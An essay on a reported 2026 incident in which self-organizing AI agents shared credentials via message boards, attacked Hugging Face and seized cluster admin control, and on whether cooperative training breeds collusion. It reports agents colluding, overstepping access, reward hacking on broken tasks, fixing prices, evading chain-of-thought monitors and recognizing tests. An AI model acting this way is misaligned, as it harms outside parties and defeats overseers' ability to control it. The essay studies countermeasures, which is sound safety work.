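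This is encouraging, but it may overstate how well monitoring would have worked in July. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so an earlier version might have missed more. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on June 27 the staff let the run continue. A more basic doubt is that the text a model writes may not reflect its reasoning, though a monitor can notice a plan to attack a company without a perfect account of that reasoning, and the July agents wrote about their plans quite openly. Agents could also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which would make text-based monitoring less reliable.

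### Could a swarm threaten human control?

Hu and Mallen have argued that swarms, groups of agents that organize themselves, create an indirect risk of an AI takeover. The newsletter Against Moloch lists a post titled *AI swarms are starting to pose indirect takeover risk*. According to the accompanying summary, the agents' hacking ability was already well known, and their self-organization was the most novel part of the recent incidents.

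In an argument that loosely follows Hu and Mallen's, Anderson expects swarms to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a swarm, an agent that picks up a more ambitious goal will want more influence and try harder to spread that goal. When developers shut down some swarms, the ones that survive will tend to be more persistent and better hidden.

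The events of July support only parts of this argument. Agents did look for help when they were stuck, but the cause was hard or impossible tasks rather than ambitious goals. As Anderson notes, the swarm kept to the goal of passing a test. The evidence for persistence is better, since agents soon rebuilt the board after OpenAI unknowingly wiped it. These agents were new, so anything that survived the wipe must have been in their training or in files left elsewhere. Anderson adds that descriptions of the incident will probably enter the training data of later models, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

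One reply to the takeover argument is that the July agents had narrow goals and were easy to stop once OpenAI knew about them. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It then blocked ExploitGym from running, and by July 23 staff reported they had shut down all work involving the internal model's family. The test setup also made the behavior more likely. OpenAI found that agents can be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they run with the instructions and software used in its products.

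The reply is right about the goals, but it understates how hard the agents were to stop. Although they made little effort to hide from people, almost ten weeks passed between the first note asking another agent for help and the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then, agents pursuing a better test score had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, so a narrow goal doesn't guarantee that agents will seek only a little power. Agents on a different model had also used keys that earlier agents left behind, which shows that a swarm can pass its gains on to models that weren't part of it. The first shutdown also missed another version of the internal model's family, which OpenAI found still in use and shut down on July 29.

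## Can agents learn to cooperate without learning to collude?

Agents can probably learn to avoid particular kinds of collusion, but nobody appears to have published a training method that removes collusion in general without harming teamwork. Luo and colleagues came closest when they nearly eliminated unchecked approvals in one model, but that result covers only one rule in one game. So developers will also need measures outside training, such as separating agents and reading their messages.

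### Why the two are hard to separate

An agent that works well in a team asks for help, shares what it finds and keeps its promises. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did all of this. A developer can't remove these skills without making agents worse at teamwork, so training has to teach them when to cooperate and with whom.

An agent has to learn to ask where a message came from and whether anyone responsible allowed the contact. For example, a subagent should act on "Please check this file and send me what you find" when its orchestrator sends it through the developer's collaboration tool, but ignore the same message in a note that a stranger left in a package service.

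Ordinary team training gives agents little practice at judging which messages to trust. If every message in training comes from a legitimate teammate, an agent loses nothing by trusting them all. Training agents individually doesn't help either if they find a forbidden channel and benefit from using it, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

Suppose an agent can solve its task alone with probability p, or with probability q if it gets an answer from another agent. A grader catches a fraction d of these forbidden exchanges and withholds the reward. Using the channel pays when

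q(1 − d) > p, that is, when d < 1 − p/q.

If p is 20% and q is 60%, the grader has to catch at least two thirds of the exchanges. If the agent can't solve the task alone, p is zero and the grader has to catch all of them.

### Stopping when a task is broken

Impossible tasks had led OpenAI's agents to misbehave well before July. On May 8, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so it tried to make the package service fetch the files. In another training task, an agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, although the site had no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. OpenAI found that agents received a positive reward in cases like this, which taught them to do it again.

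OpenAI now wants graders to reward agents for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. How large should that reward be? Suppose an agent thinks there is a 35% chance that its task is impossible, and a 5% chance that it can solve the task honestly if it is possible. Getting an answer from a peer would work 60% of the time, but the grader catches 90% of such exchanges. The grader also pays s for reporting a broken task, provided the task really is broken. The agent can expect

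- 0.65 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 from honest work,
- 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 from a peer's answer, and
- 0.35s from reporting the task.

With no reward for reporting, cheating is the best choice. With a reporting reward of s = 0.2, reporting brings 0.07 and beats both alternatives. But with s = 1, reporting brings 0.35, and the agent would give up even on a task it would have a 50% chance of solving if the task were possible, since honest work would bring only about 0.33. The reward has to be large enough that reporting beats cheating, but small enough that giving up on such tasks isn't attractive. The developer also has to know which tasks are broken, and for much of ExploitGym nobody knows this.

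A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is encouraging. Anthropic altered ordinary computer tasks so that the intended solution no longer existed, for example by asking the model to label a GitHub issue that wasn't there. Opus 4.8 was less likely than any earlier Claude model to invent a workaround instead of telling the user, and suitable instructions lowered the rate further. The test involved no other agents, so it doesn't show whether the model would still stop if another agent offered it a workaround.

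### Distrusting other agents' instructions

OpenAI is also building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. It wants agents to stay within their original task and permissions even after they meet a persuasive peer or find exposed credentials. OpenAI announced this work in August without giving results.

For this to work, agents need a reliable way to recognize authorized instructions. A developer could send real assignments through a channel that other agents can't write to. Digital signatures alone wouldn't be enough. The July agents that signed their messages could show who wrote them, but not that anyone responsible had approved the request.

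Even imperfect distrust could stop a bad plan from spreading in a small group. Suppose every agent that joins the plan reaches n others, each of which joins with probability a. Each agent then recruits na others on average, and the plan keeps growing at first only if na is greater than 1. If training cuts a from 30% to 3%, a plan that reaches 20 agents at a time will die out, because 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. On a message board with 500 readers, each agent would still recruit 15 others on average. Distrust training therefore works much better when developers also limit how many others each agent can reach.

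Agents that are too distrustful make poor subagents. If each of 100 subagents independently refuses 2% of its genuine assignments by mistake, the chance that all of them accept is only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The orchestrator could repeat a request after a refusal, but an agent asking for something forbidden could do the same.

Distrusting unfamiliar agents also doesn't help when the orchestrator itself goes wrong, because its orders come through the approved channel. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and AISI lightly reviewed tests of Opus 4.8 for attempts to compromise AI safety measures. They found one clear case of seriously concerning behavior, in which the model was following another AI system's instructions.

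### What happened when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents

Anthropic has already tried to make a model harder for other agents to exploit, with bad side effects. These appeared in Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs simulation in which agents run competing vending machines at one location and can message and trade with each other. According to Anderson, whose account the record only partly supports, Claude began to lie, form cartels and refuse refunds after this training, and the behavior disappeared when Anthropic removed the training.

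Anthropic confirms that it trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. It found that this training had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8's training. Anthropic didn't mention cartels in its explanation. The training may not have started them, since Futurism reported that the earlier Opus 4.6 had also formed one.

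Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs no longer found the earlier models' deception and attempts to gain power over rivals. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that "it's a business strategy", and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so more to avoid punishment than for ethical reasons.

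Opus 4.8 was also much easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and paid honest suppliers about twice as much. In the single-agent version, where a model starts with $500 and runs its business for a simulated year, Opus 4.8 finished with far less money than Opus 4.7.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7, final balance | Opus 4.8, final balance |
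|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs suspects that this filled its memory and made it forget more. But Anthropic attributes the model's weakness against scammers and in negotiation to the removal of that training. Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an agent reads, although Anthropic's safeguards closed the gap in practice. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the removed training was the likely reason for this vulnerability, which matters for an agent that reads a rogue message board.

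Collusion became more common again in a later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Models often identify these tests as simulations in which no real customer will suffer, so their behavior may differ in a real shop.

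An agent can resist exploitation without exploiting others. In the five Arena runs that Andon Labs reported with Fable 5, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to fix prices, yet it finished ahead of Fable 5. It had also beaten Opus 4.8 in an earlier comparison. In a later test, GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds and won, while Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face. Good conduct toward business rivals is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when other agents offer to help it cheat.

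### Instructions and software in OpenAI's products

OpenAI found a way to reduce one kind of harm without retraining the model. The hundredfold drop in attacks mentioned earlier comes from a test it built after the incident. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI replaced the lightweight instructions it uses in research with the instructions and software from its Codex coding product. Those instructions encourage agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

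Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or refers them to the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the July incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured break-ins rather than cooperation. The first message board in May required no break-in, so an agent that only posted answers there would have passed the new test. OpenAI doesn't report whether the agents in its test could contact one another, so the result can't show whether they would have resisted a peer's request.

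A hundredfold reduction can also leave a serious risk when many agents run at once. Suppose each of 1,200 agents would attack an outside system 50% of the time under research instructions and 0.5% of the time under product instructions. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one attacks under product instructions would still be 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. In July, one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and hundreds could use them. Product instructions would limit how many agents take part, but they wouldn't keep one agent's discovery from spreading if the agents shared a channel.

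It is still worth giving agents explicit limits, which stopped the favors in the experiments by Choudhury and colleagues.

### Changing the reward

If sharing reward teaches agents to sacrifice themselves for one another, a developer can reduce how much reward they share. That would discourage sacrifices, but it would do little to prevent favors that require no sacrifice, such as overlooking another agent's mistake.

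A developer could instead make reward sharing depend on the setting. For example, the developer could set τ, the shared part of the reward, to 0.8 when the official collaboration tool is on and to 0 when it is off, and let agents see which applies. This may not be enough, since Baker's agents still cooperated with willing partners when they shared no reward. The developer would also need to withhold reward for results that agents obtained through forbidden contact.

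Developers can also reward each agent for its own useful contribution, which improved accuracy when Wu and colleagues tried it. Anderson warns that agents trained this way may take credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody can copy it. This approach could therefore reduce collusion but increase conflict between agents.

Penalties address collusion more directly. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and others in which pricing programs had learned to collude. Penalizing programs for charging more than the market average sharply reduced collusion, and high penalties almost eliminated it. This was possible because prices are easy to measure, but developers have no such simple measure of whether one agent covered for another.

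Anderson expects that agents under such pressure could learn subtler collusion as long as collusion brings high rewards. Suppose open collusion gains an agent 10 points and a grader catches it 80% of the time, while hidden collusion gains 6 points and is caught 5% of the time. With a penalty of 20 points, open collusion averages 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6 points and hidden collusion averages 6 − 0.05 × 20 = 5, so training would push the agent toward hiding its collusion.

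To deter the hidden version, the penalty would have to exceed 120 points. A penalty that large could also deter honest teamwork. If teamwork is worth 4 points and the grader wrongly flags it 4% of the time, a 120-point penalty would take an average of 4.8 points from an honest agent, which would do better to work alone. Better detection is therefore more useful than harsher penalties. A developer should also keep at least one monitor out of the reward to check whether collusion has become rarer or has only changed form.

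### Isolation and open channels

Agents can't exchange messages if they can't affect anything another agent sees. If 1,200 agents share one service they can all write to, 719,400 pairs could make contact. If the developer divides them into separate teams of five, only 2,400 pairs could. Isolation also works regardless of the agents' motives, which matters when nobody knows what training taught them.

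Finding every shared object is difficult. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service on July 5 and 6, it removed the shared login from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. By July 8, agents had found that they could create folders without logging in, and they wrote messages in the folder names. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from its research containers. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. These measures may still leave faint signals, since Idowu and colleagues note that agents could coordinate through the timing or order of their actions.

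Isolating agents also loses whatever they gain by working together. Clark reports that the Google DeepMind researchers who studied cheating on mathematical proofs recommend that agents that need to talk do so through explicit channels that humans and other agents can inspect. Agents with a convenient official channel may have less reason to build a secret one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

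A developer can discover a plan that many agents discuss by reading a small share of their messages. If the developer reads a random 1% of messages, the chance of missing all 300 messages about a plan is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This sample would have included about a dozen messages from the first three hours of the main July board. A few agents that already had an understanding might need only one or two messages, which sampling would probably miss.

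An open channel can also help agents collude, as Anthropic's sellers did when they matched each other's prices on a public board. Idowu and colleagues suggest hiding competitors' current moves from sellers, delaying feedback and limiting messages to what the task requires, but such limits could make a software team's work harder. Anderson adds that if training limits the length of messages, agents may learn a terse style that humans can't easily read. A developer who wants readable messages may have to accept longer ones.

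### Letting agents report and restrain each other

Agents in a group often see misconduct before any human does, as the protesters in the DeepMind study did. A better system than the one in that study would send complaints to a monitor that responds during the run, and let an agent freeze a disputed result until someone has checked it.

Agents also need a reason to report, which the team training in *Avalon-M1* didn't give them. Developers could reward accurate reports directly, or include training tasks in which an honest report is the correct result. The rules need to be clear as well. Vending-Bench agents had a tool for reporting unfair behavior, but Opus 4.8 colluded after reasoning that the rules didn't forbid it.

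The main drawback of having agents report collusion is false reports. Suppose 10 of 10,000 interactions involve collusion. If agents report half of these and wrongly report 1% of the honest ones, the developer receives about 105 reports, of which 5 are correct. Someone has to check them all. Agents that gain from a rival's punishment may also file false reports on purpose.

Agents with power over each other can abuse it, as Anthropic's agents with conflicting tasks did. It seems safer to let agents flag a problem or pause a result, and leave lasting punishments to a human or an independent monitor. A pause can do harm too, but someone can lift it.

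### Monitors from another model family

Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. This reduces the chance that both fail on the same cases, and a monitor from another company is less likely to have trained as a teammate of the agents.

A less capable monitor can catch more misbehavior if its failures are less correlated with the agent's. In the earlier example, a monitor with blind spots on 10% of tasks missed 70 of 100 cases of misbehavior when its failures had a correlation of 0.2 with the agent's. An outside monitor with blind spots on 25% of tasks would miss only 25 cases if its failures were independent of the agent's. It would lose this advantage if the correlation rose to about 0.1, which is possible because developers train their models on much of the same text.

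Some evidence suggests that variety also reduces collusion among the agents themselves. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and others in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and they used different algorithms. But variety within one company may not be enough, as the two OpenAI models showed in July. A company may also hesitate to use a competitor's model if that means showing it confidential transcripts.

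### Rules borrowed from human institutions

Leniency for the first firm to confess can give cartel members a strong incentive to betray the cartel. MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros this way in the European truck cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving the largest benefit to the first agent to report a scheme and smaller benefits to later ones.

Banerjee (2023) proposes a way to stop pricing agents from colluding. The platform promises extra income to the first seller that cuts a collusive price, but pays only if the others retaliate. In the example of the two shops, each earns 200 euros a day at a price of 8. A shop that drops to 7 earns 300 on the first day, then only 50 a day once its rival retaliates. If the platform guarantees it 200 a day from the second day on, cutting the price is always better than staying at 8. Both shops then have a reason to cut first, and in theory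 prices return to the competitive level without the platform paying anything.

Such schemes depend on self-interest, so agents that learned to value each other's rewards would need a larger inducement to report, as the earlier bounty calculation showed. Agents might also take turns colluding and confessing to collect the benefits. And an agent that colludes out of learned habit may be unable to confess because it doesn't recognize that it is colluding.

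Punishment is also hard to carry over to AI systems. A platform can ban an agent, but the agent's owner can send back a slightly altered copy under a new name. To penalize repeat offenses, the platform would have to track owners as well as agents.

Regulators also rotate their staff to keep them from growing too close to the firms they oversee. The equivalent for AI systems is to regularly replace agents or monitors with fresh copies. Cahyono's results with fresh copies support this. But replacement discards useful knowledge of the task, and it can't remove a disposition that every copy acquired in training.

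These measures can interfere with one another. Idowu and colleagues point out that restrictions on communication may keep agents from reporting a scheme they are part of. A developer that isolates its agents should therefore leave each one a direct way to reach a human or an independent monitor.

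## Does this kind of collusion get too little attention?

Until the summer of 2026, collusion among AI agents got less attention than it deserved. That is much less true now. But very few researchers seem to be studying whether cooperative training makes agents more likely to collude, the question OpenAI's account of the incidents raises.

The two claims are easy to run together, but most tests of whether agents collude reveal little about whether training made them do it.

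### A field built around one powerful system

For years, AI safety researchers mostly imagined a single system that became far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), probably the best-known early book on the subject, considered a world with several such systems but suggested that one of them might later dominate. People who expect one system to dominate have little reason to study how the systems interact before then.

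This way of thinking also affected how people reacted to the attack on Hugging Face. Critics point out that several analyses described it as a group failure, then focused mainly on whether a single model might someday take over. They also complain that multi-agent research rarely makes the front page of LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two websites where many safety researchers discuss their work.

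This kind of collusion has received too little attention, but researchers did know about the danger. Drexler was already arguing about collusion between AI systems in 2019, and *Secret Collusion Among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) studied how agents could hide messages in ordinary text. But researchers didn't make the problem a top priority, and they tended to picture secret plots rather than agents that help each other on an open message board.

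### Warnings before the incidents

Anderson thinks that people had anticipated all of the recent incidents. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that a group of agents might develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single agent had. Another paper, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, warned of rogue swarms and of attacks split into harmless-looking parts. In February 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, discussed how to improve themselves, acquire computing power and evade oversight. Moltbook was a weaker warning than it seemed, because nobody could verify what the agents claimed to have done and a person can get an agent to post almost anything.

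These papers show that researchers knew agents might collude, but not that a sensible developer would have dealt with this danger first. A survey's long list of dangers will look like foresight when one of them comes true. It is more damning that OpenAI's staff saw the actual message board in June and let the run continue.

Monitoring is another example. Anderson says Makins and colleagues have shown that a monitor that reads each agent's record separately fails to catch a harmful task split among several agents. Yet he knows of no current monitoring method that reads the records together.

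### What developers test for

Anderson also complained in late August that system cards contained almost no multi-agent tests. The complaint was out of date eight days later, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with a section on unintended communication between agents.

In one test, OpenAI gave agents problems much like those in the July incident and searched their chains of thought for speculation about other agents they might contact. In the other, each agent had a browsing task but no internet access. It could reach a simulated message board that OpenAI had filled with instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Nearly every agent found the board, as OpenAI intended.

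| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Speculated about other agents and contacting them | 43% | under 4% |
| Engaged with the message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the board's improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

This is a big improvement if the numbers reflect how the models actually behave. But the first row counts only what the models wrote down, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Part of the drop may come from Astra writing less of it down. That can't explain the last row, since following an instruction is an action, but Astra might have behaved well there because it recognized a test. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

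A more basic problem is that the message board test puts one agent in front of text that OpenAI prepared, so the supposed peers can't divide up work or persuade a reluctant agent, as the July agents did. OpenAI also acknowledges that neither test measures how readily agents contact other agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding software, although it had noticed them doing this in internal testing. That setting is probably the closest to the one in which the models learned to collaborate.

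OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) appears to add another test, of whether a model will refuse to help another agent. This is based on the title of a section, "Don't Help Peer", which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, so good scores are becoming weaker evidence of good behavior.

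It is less clear how far Anthropic and Google have followed. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a section on agent safety, with topics including malicious influence campaigns and prompt injection. These topics concern people misusing or hijacking agents rather than agents colluding. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. None of these categories is specific to groups of agents, although a test of collusion would fit under loss of control, where Google assesses cheating and overreach.

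### Why the subject was easy to overlook

Developers usually treat cooperation among agents as a selling point. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists multi-agent orchestration among the capabilities tested, along with coding and mathematics. In a table of benchmark results from R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, when it works as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents work together, which is 44% fewer failures. Developers can advertise a gain like this, but they have no comparable figure for collusion that didn't happen. If the same training improved teamwork and also made collusion more likely, the usual benchmarks would show only the improvement in teamwork.

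Cost is another obstacle. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a single agent misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 300 independent runs would be

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so about 300 clean runs are enough. Now suppose the worry is that a group of 1,000 agents will start to collude. Agents that read each other's messages don't behave independently, so the whole group counts as one run. The developer needs 300 groups, or 300,000 agents, to reach the same confidence. Smaller groups are cheaper, but a test with groups of five might never include an agent that makes a lucky discovery, like the one that found the Hugging Face credentials.

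Outside researchers can't easily do this work instead, because they don't know which models were trained with other agents. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra just after tracing part of the July incident to such training, but the card's section on data and training describes reinforcement learning in general terms and doesn't mention training with other agents.

Developers don't always disclose incidents either. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki), Von Arx and three colleagues write that they believe OpenAI discovered the agents' posts on the German wiki and kept quiet. They think these agents were probably a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face, which would mean that OpenAI's agents organized themselves at least twice. Outsiders can't tell how common such incidents are as long as they have to find them by searching the web.

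Much of the research on collusion has been about prices, because economists can calculate the competitive price in advance and treat anything well above it as suspicious, and because competition authorities already want to know whether sellers are colluding. There is no comparable baseline for how often one agent should help another with its work. Most of the pricing studies are about coordination that arises incidentally, so they help little in understanding agents that were trained to cooperate.

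### Would fixing each agent be enough?

Perhaps the incidents of 2026 were ordinary reward hacking by many agents, which found each other because they were already looking for ways to cheat. If that fully explains the incidents, a developer that trains each agent not to cheat will end the collusion without having to study it.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra give this view some support. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the flag in the surrounding test equipment, where agents weren't supposed to look. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks without cheating. OpenAI had not built training tasks around this kind of trap, though it penalized cheating elsewhere in training. So cheating and interest in other agents fell together, as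 we would expect if they had the same cause.

They might also have fallen for separate reasons. A message board full of improper instructions is much like a prompt injection, and OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to resist those. On OpenAI's test of resistance to instructions hidden in outside material, the success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Astra may also have had some of OpenAI's new training in distrusting unauthorized instructions. These results can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing the tendency to cheat and how much from training about other agents in particular. If most of it came from training about other agents, that is an argument for paying attention to collusion.

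Aligning individual agents is also far from solved. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked outside targets or took similar malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the challenges were simulated, so it might be more careful with real targets, but AISI isn't sure of that.

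A low rate of attempted contact matters more when many agents are running. By OpenAI's count, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of the hard ExploitGym runs. If a developer launched 10,000 such agents, that rate would mean about 20 attempts. Even a few attempts can matter, since the message board in May grew out of a few notes that other agents happened to find.

Agents that behave well alone might also behave worse in groups. Anderson cites research by Shen and colleagues, who found that organizations of AI agents often act less ethically than the same model does by itself. This is a reason to test groups even if every member passes tests individually.

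### Do other multi-agent failures matter more?

Someone could agree that groups of agents need more study but still think collusion is the wrong thing to worry about, because most groups may instead have trouble cooperating. Anthropic observed in August that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result. They do worse when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals, which led to wasted requests and sabotage in Anthropic's experiments. Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger, since training agents to compete could make them exploitative.

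There is also some doubt about how much more dangerous a coordinated group is than the same number of separate agents. Anthropic's results suggest that a coordinated swarm finds about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that process the same amount of text. Anderson replies that coordination probably helps more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and one agent can use another's discovery to decide where to look.

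Collusion is easier to neglect than miscoordination, though it is very likely less common at the moment. Miscoordination makes work late or broken, so a developer has good reason to notice it. But if the agents on a team approve each other's bad work, the developer may see a team that finishes on time.

A developer whose agents keep getting in each other's way will probably respond with more training in teamwork. If that training makes agents more willing to help each other against the developer's wishes, fixing this common problem will worsen the rare problem of collusion. This is the best reason to study trained cooperation in particular, and it applies even to people who care mainly about conflict and miscoordination.

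### How attention has grown

Attention rose quickly in August 2026. Anthropic published its experiments with groups of agents on August 13. On August 26, OpenAI and the outside investigators released their reports on the attack, and Anderson published his lessons from it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3, and the findings about the German wiki came out the next day.

Newspapers and news sites covered the incidents heavily and began to report on experiments too. The Semafor article *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) described eight simulations by the company Emergence AI. New academic tests appeared at about the same time, including those by Hagag and colleagues and by Choudhury and colleagues.

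Some of this interest predates the scandal. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, published a page on scaling AI safety for "a multi-agent world" in June, before the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation treats collusion as its own research area. It wants to fund ways to detect and prevent collusion, general results about what makes it easier or harder, and benchmarks, ideally including a major and complex one. Its description of the area gives no funding figure, so it doesn't show how large the effort is.

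The foundation's list of conditions worth studying includes the agents' similarity, number, communication and objectives, but not how they learned to work together. A study of team training would probably still qualify, since training affects agents' objectives and the list is open-ended. But the foundation is unlikely to fund a project that only shows a correlation in one setting. This is sensible, and it means a first comparison of team-trained and solo-trained agents would need to cover several kinds of task.

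The new work mostly measures how models behave after training. *Avalon-M1* is the main exception, but even Zarov and colleagues had no copy of the model trained alone to compare it with. Attention to collusion has risen sharply, but very little of the work tests whether cooperative training causes it.

### What would be enough?

A subject is neglected if more work on it would do more good than the same work elsewhere. Nobody can measure that directly, but a few counts would make the argument less subjective.

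The simplest way to check whether this kind of collusion gets too little attention is to count papers. The count would have to separate studies of pricing from studies of agents that are supposed to share work, or the pricing literature would make the subject look better studied than it is. It should also record how many studies compare copies of one model trained with and without team reward.

Funders could publish their spending on collusion separately from their other multi-agent grants. Developers could report what share of their agents work in teams and what share of their safety tests use teams, since outsiders can't work out either figure. If a developer ran 40% of its agents in teams but used teams in only 2% of its safety tests, it would have a hard time arguing that it took the risk from groups of agents seriously.

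Counting papers can mislead, because we might learn less about trained cooperation from a hundred papers on secret partners in card games than from one controlled training run. A better measure is whether developers have answered the important questions. At a minimum, a system card for a model sold partly on its teamwork should state whether the agents shared a reward in training. It should also report tests in which agents can recruit one another, in groups large enough for one agent's discovery to spread. Developers should also disclose incidents before outsiders find them.

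The most useful step would be to run the experiment proposed earlier, which compares solo-trained and team-trained copies of one model. A developer could start with a small model, which would cost far less to train than a leading one. If the team-trained copies colluded much more, almost every developer that trains agents to work together would need to recheck its models. If they colluded no more often, cooperative training would deserve less suspicion than it gets now, and the money would be better spent on stopping individual agents from cheating.
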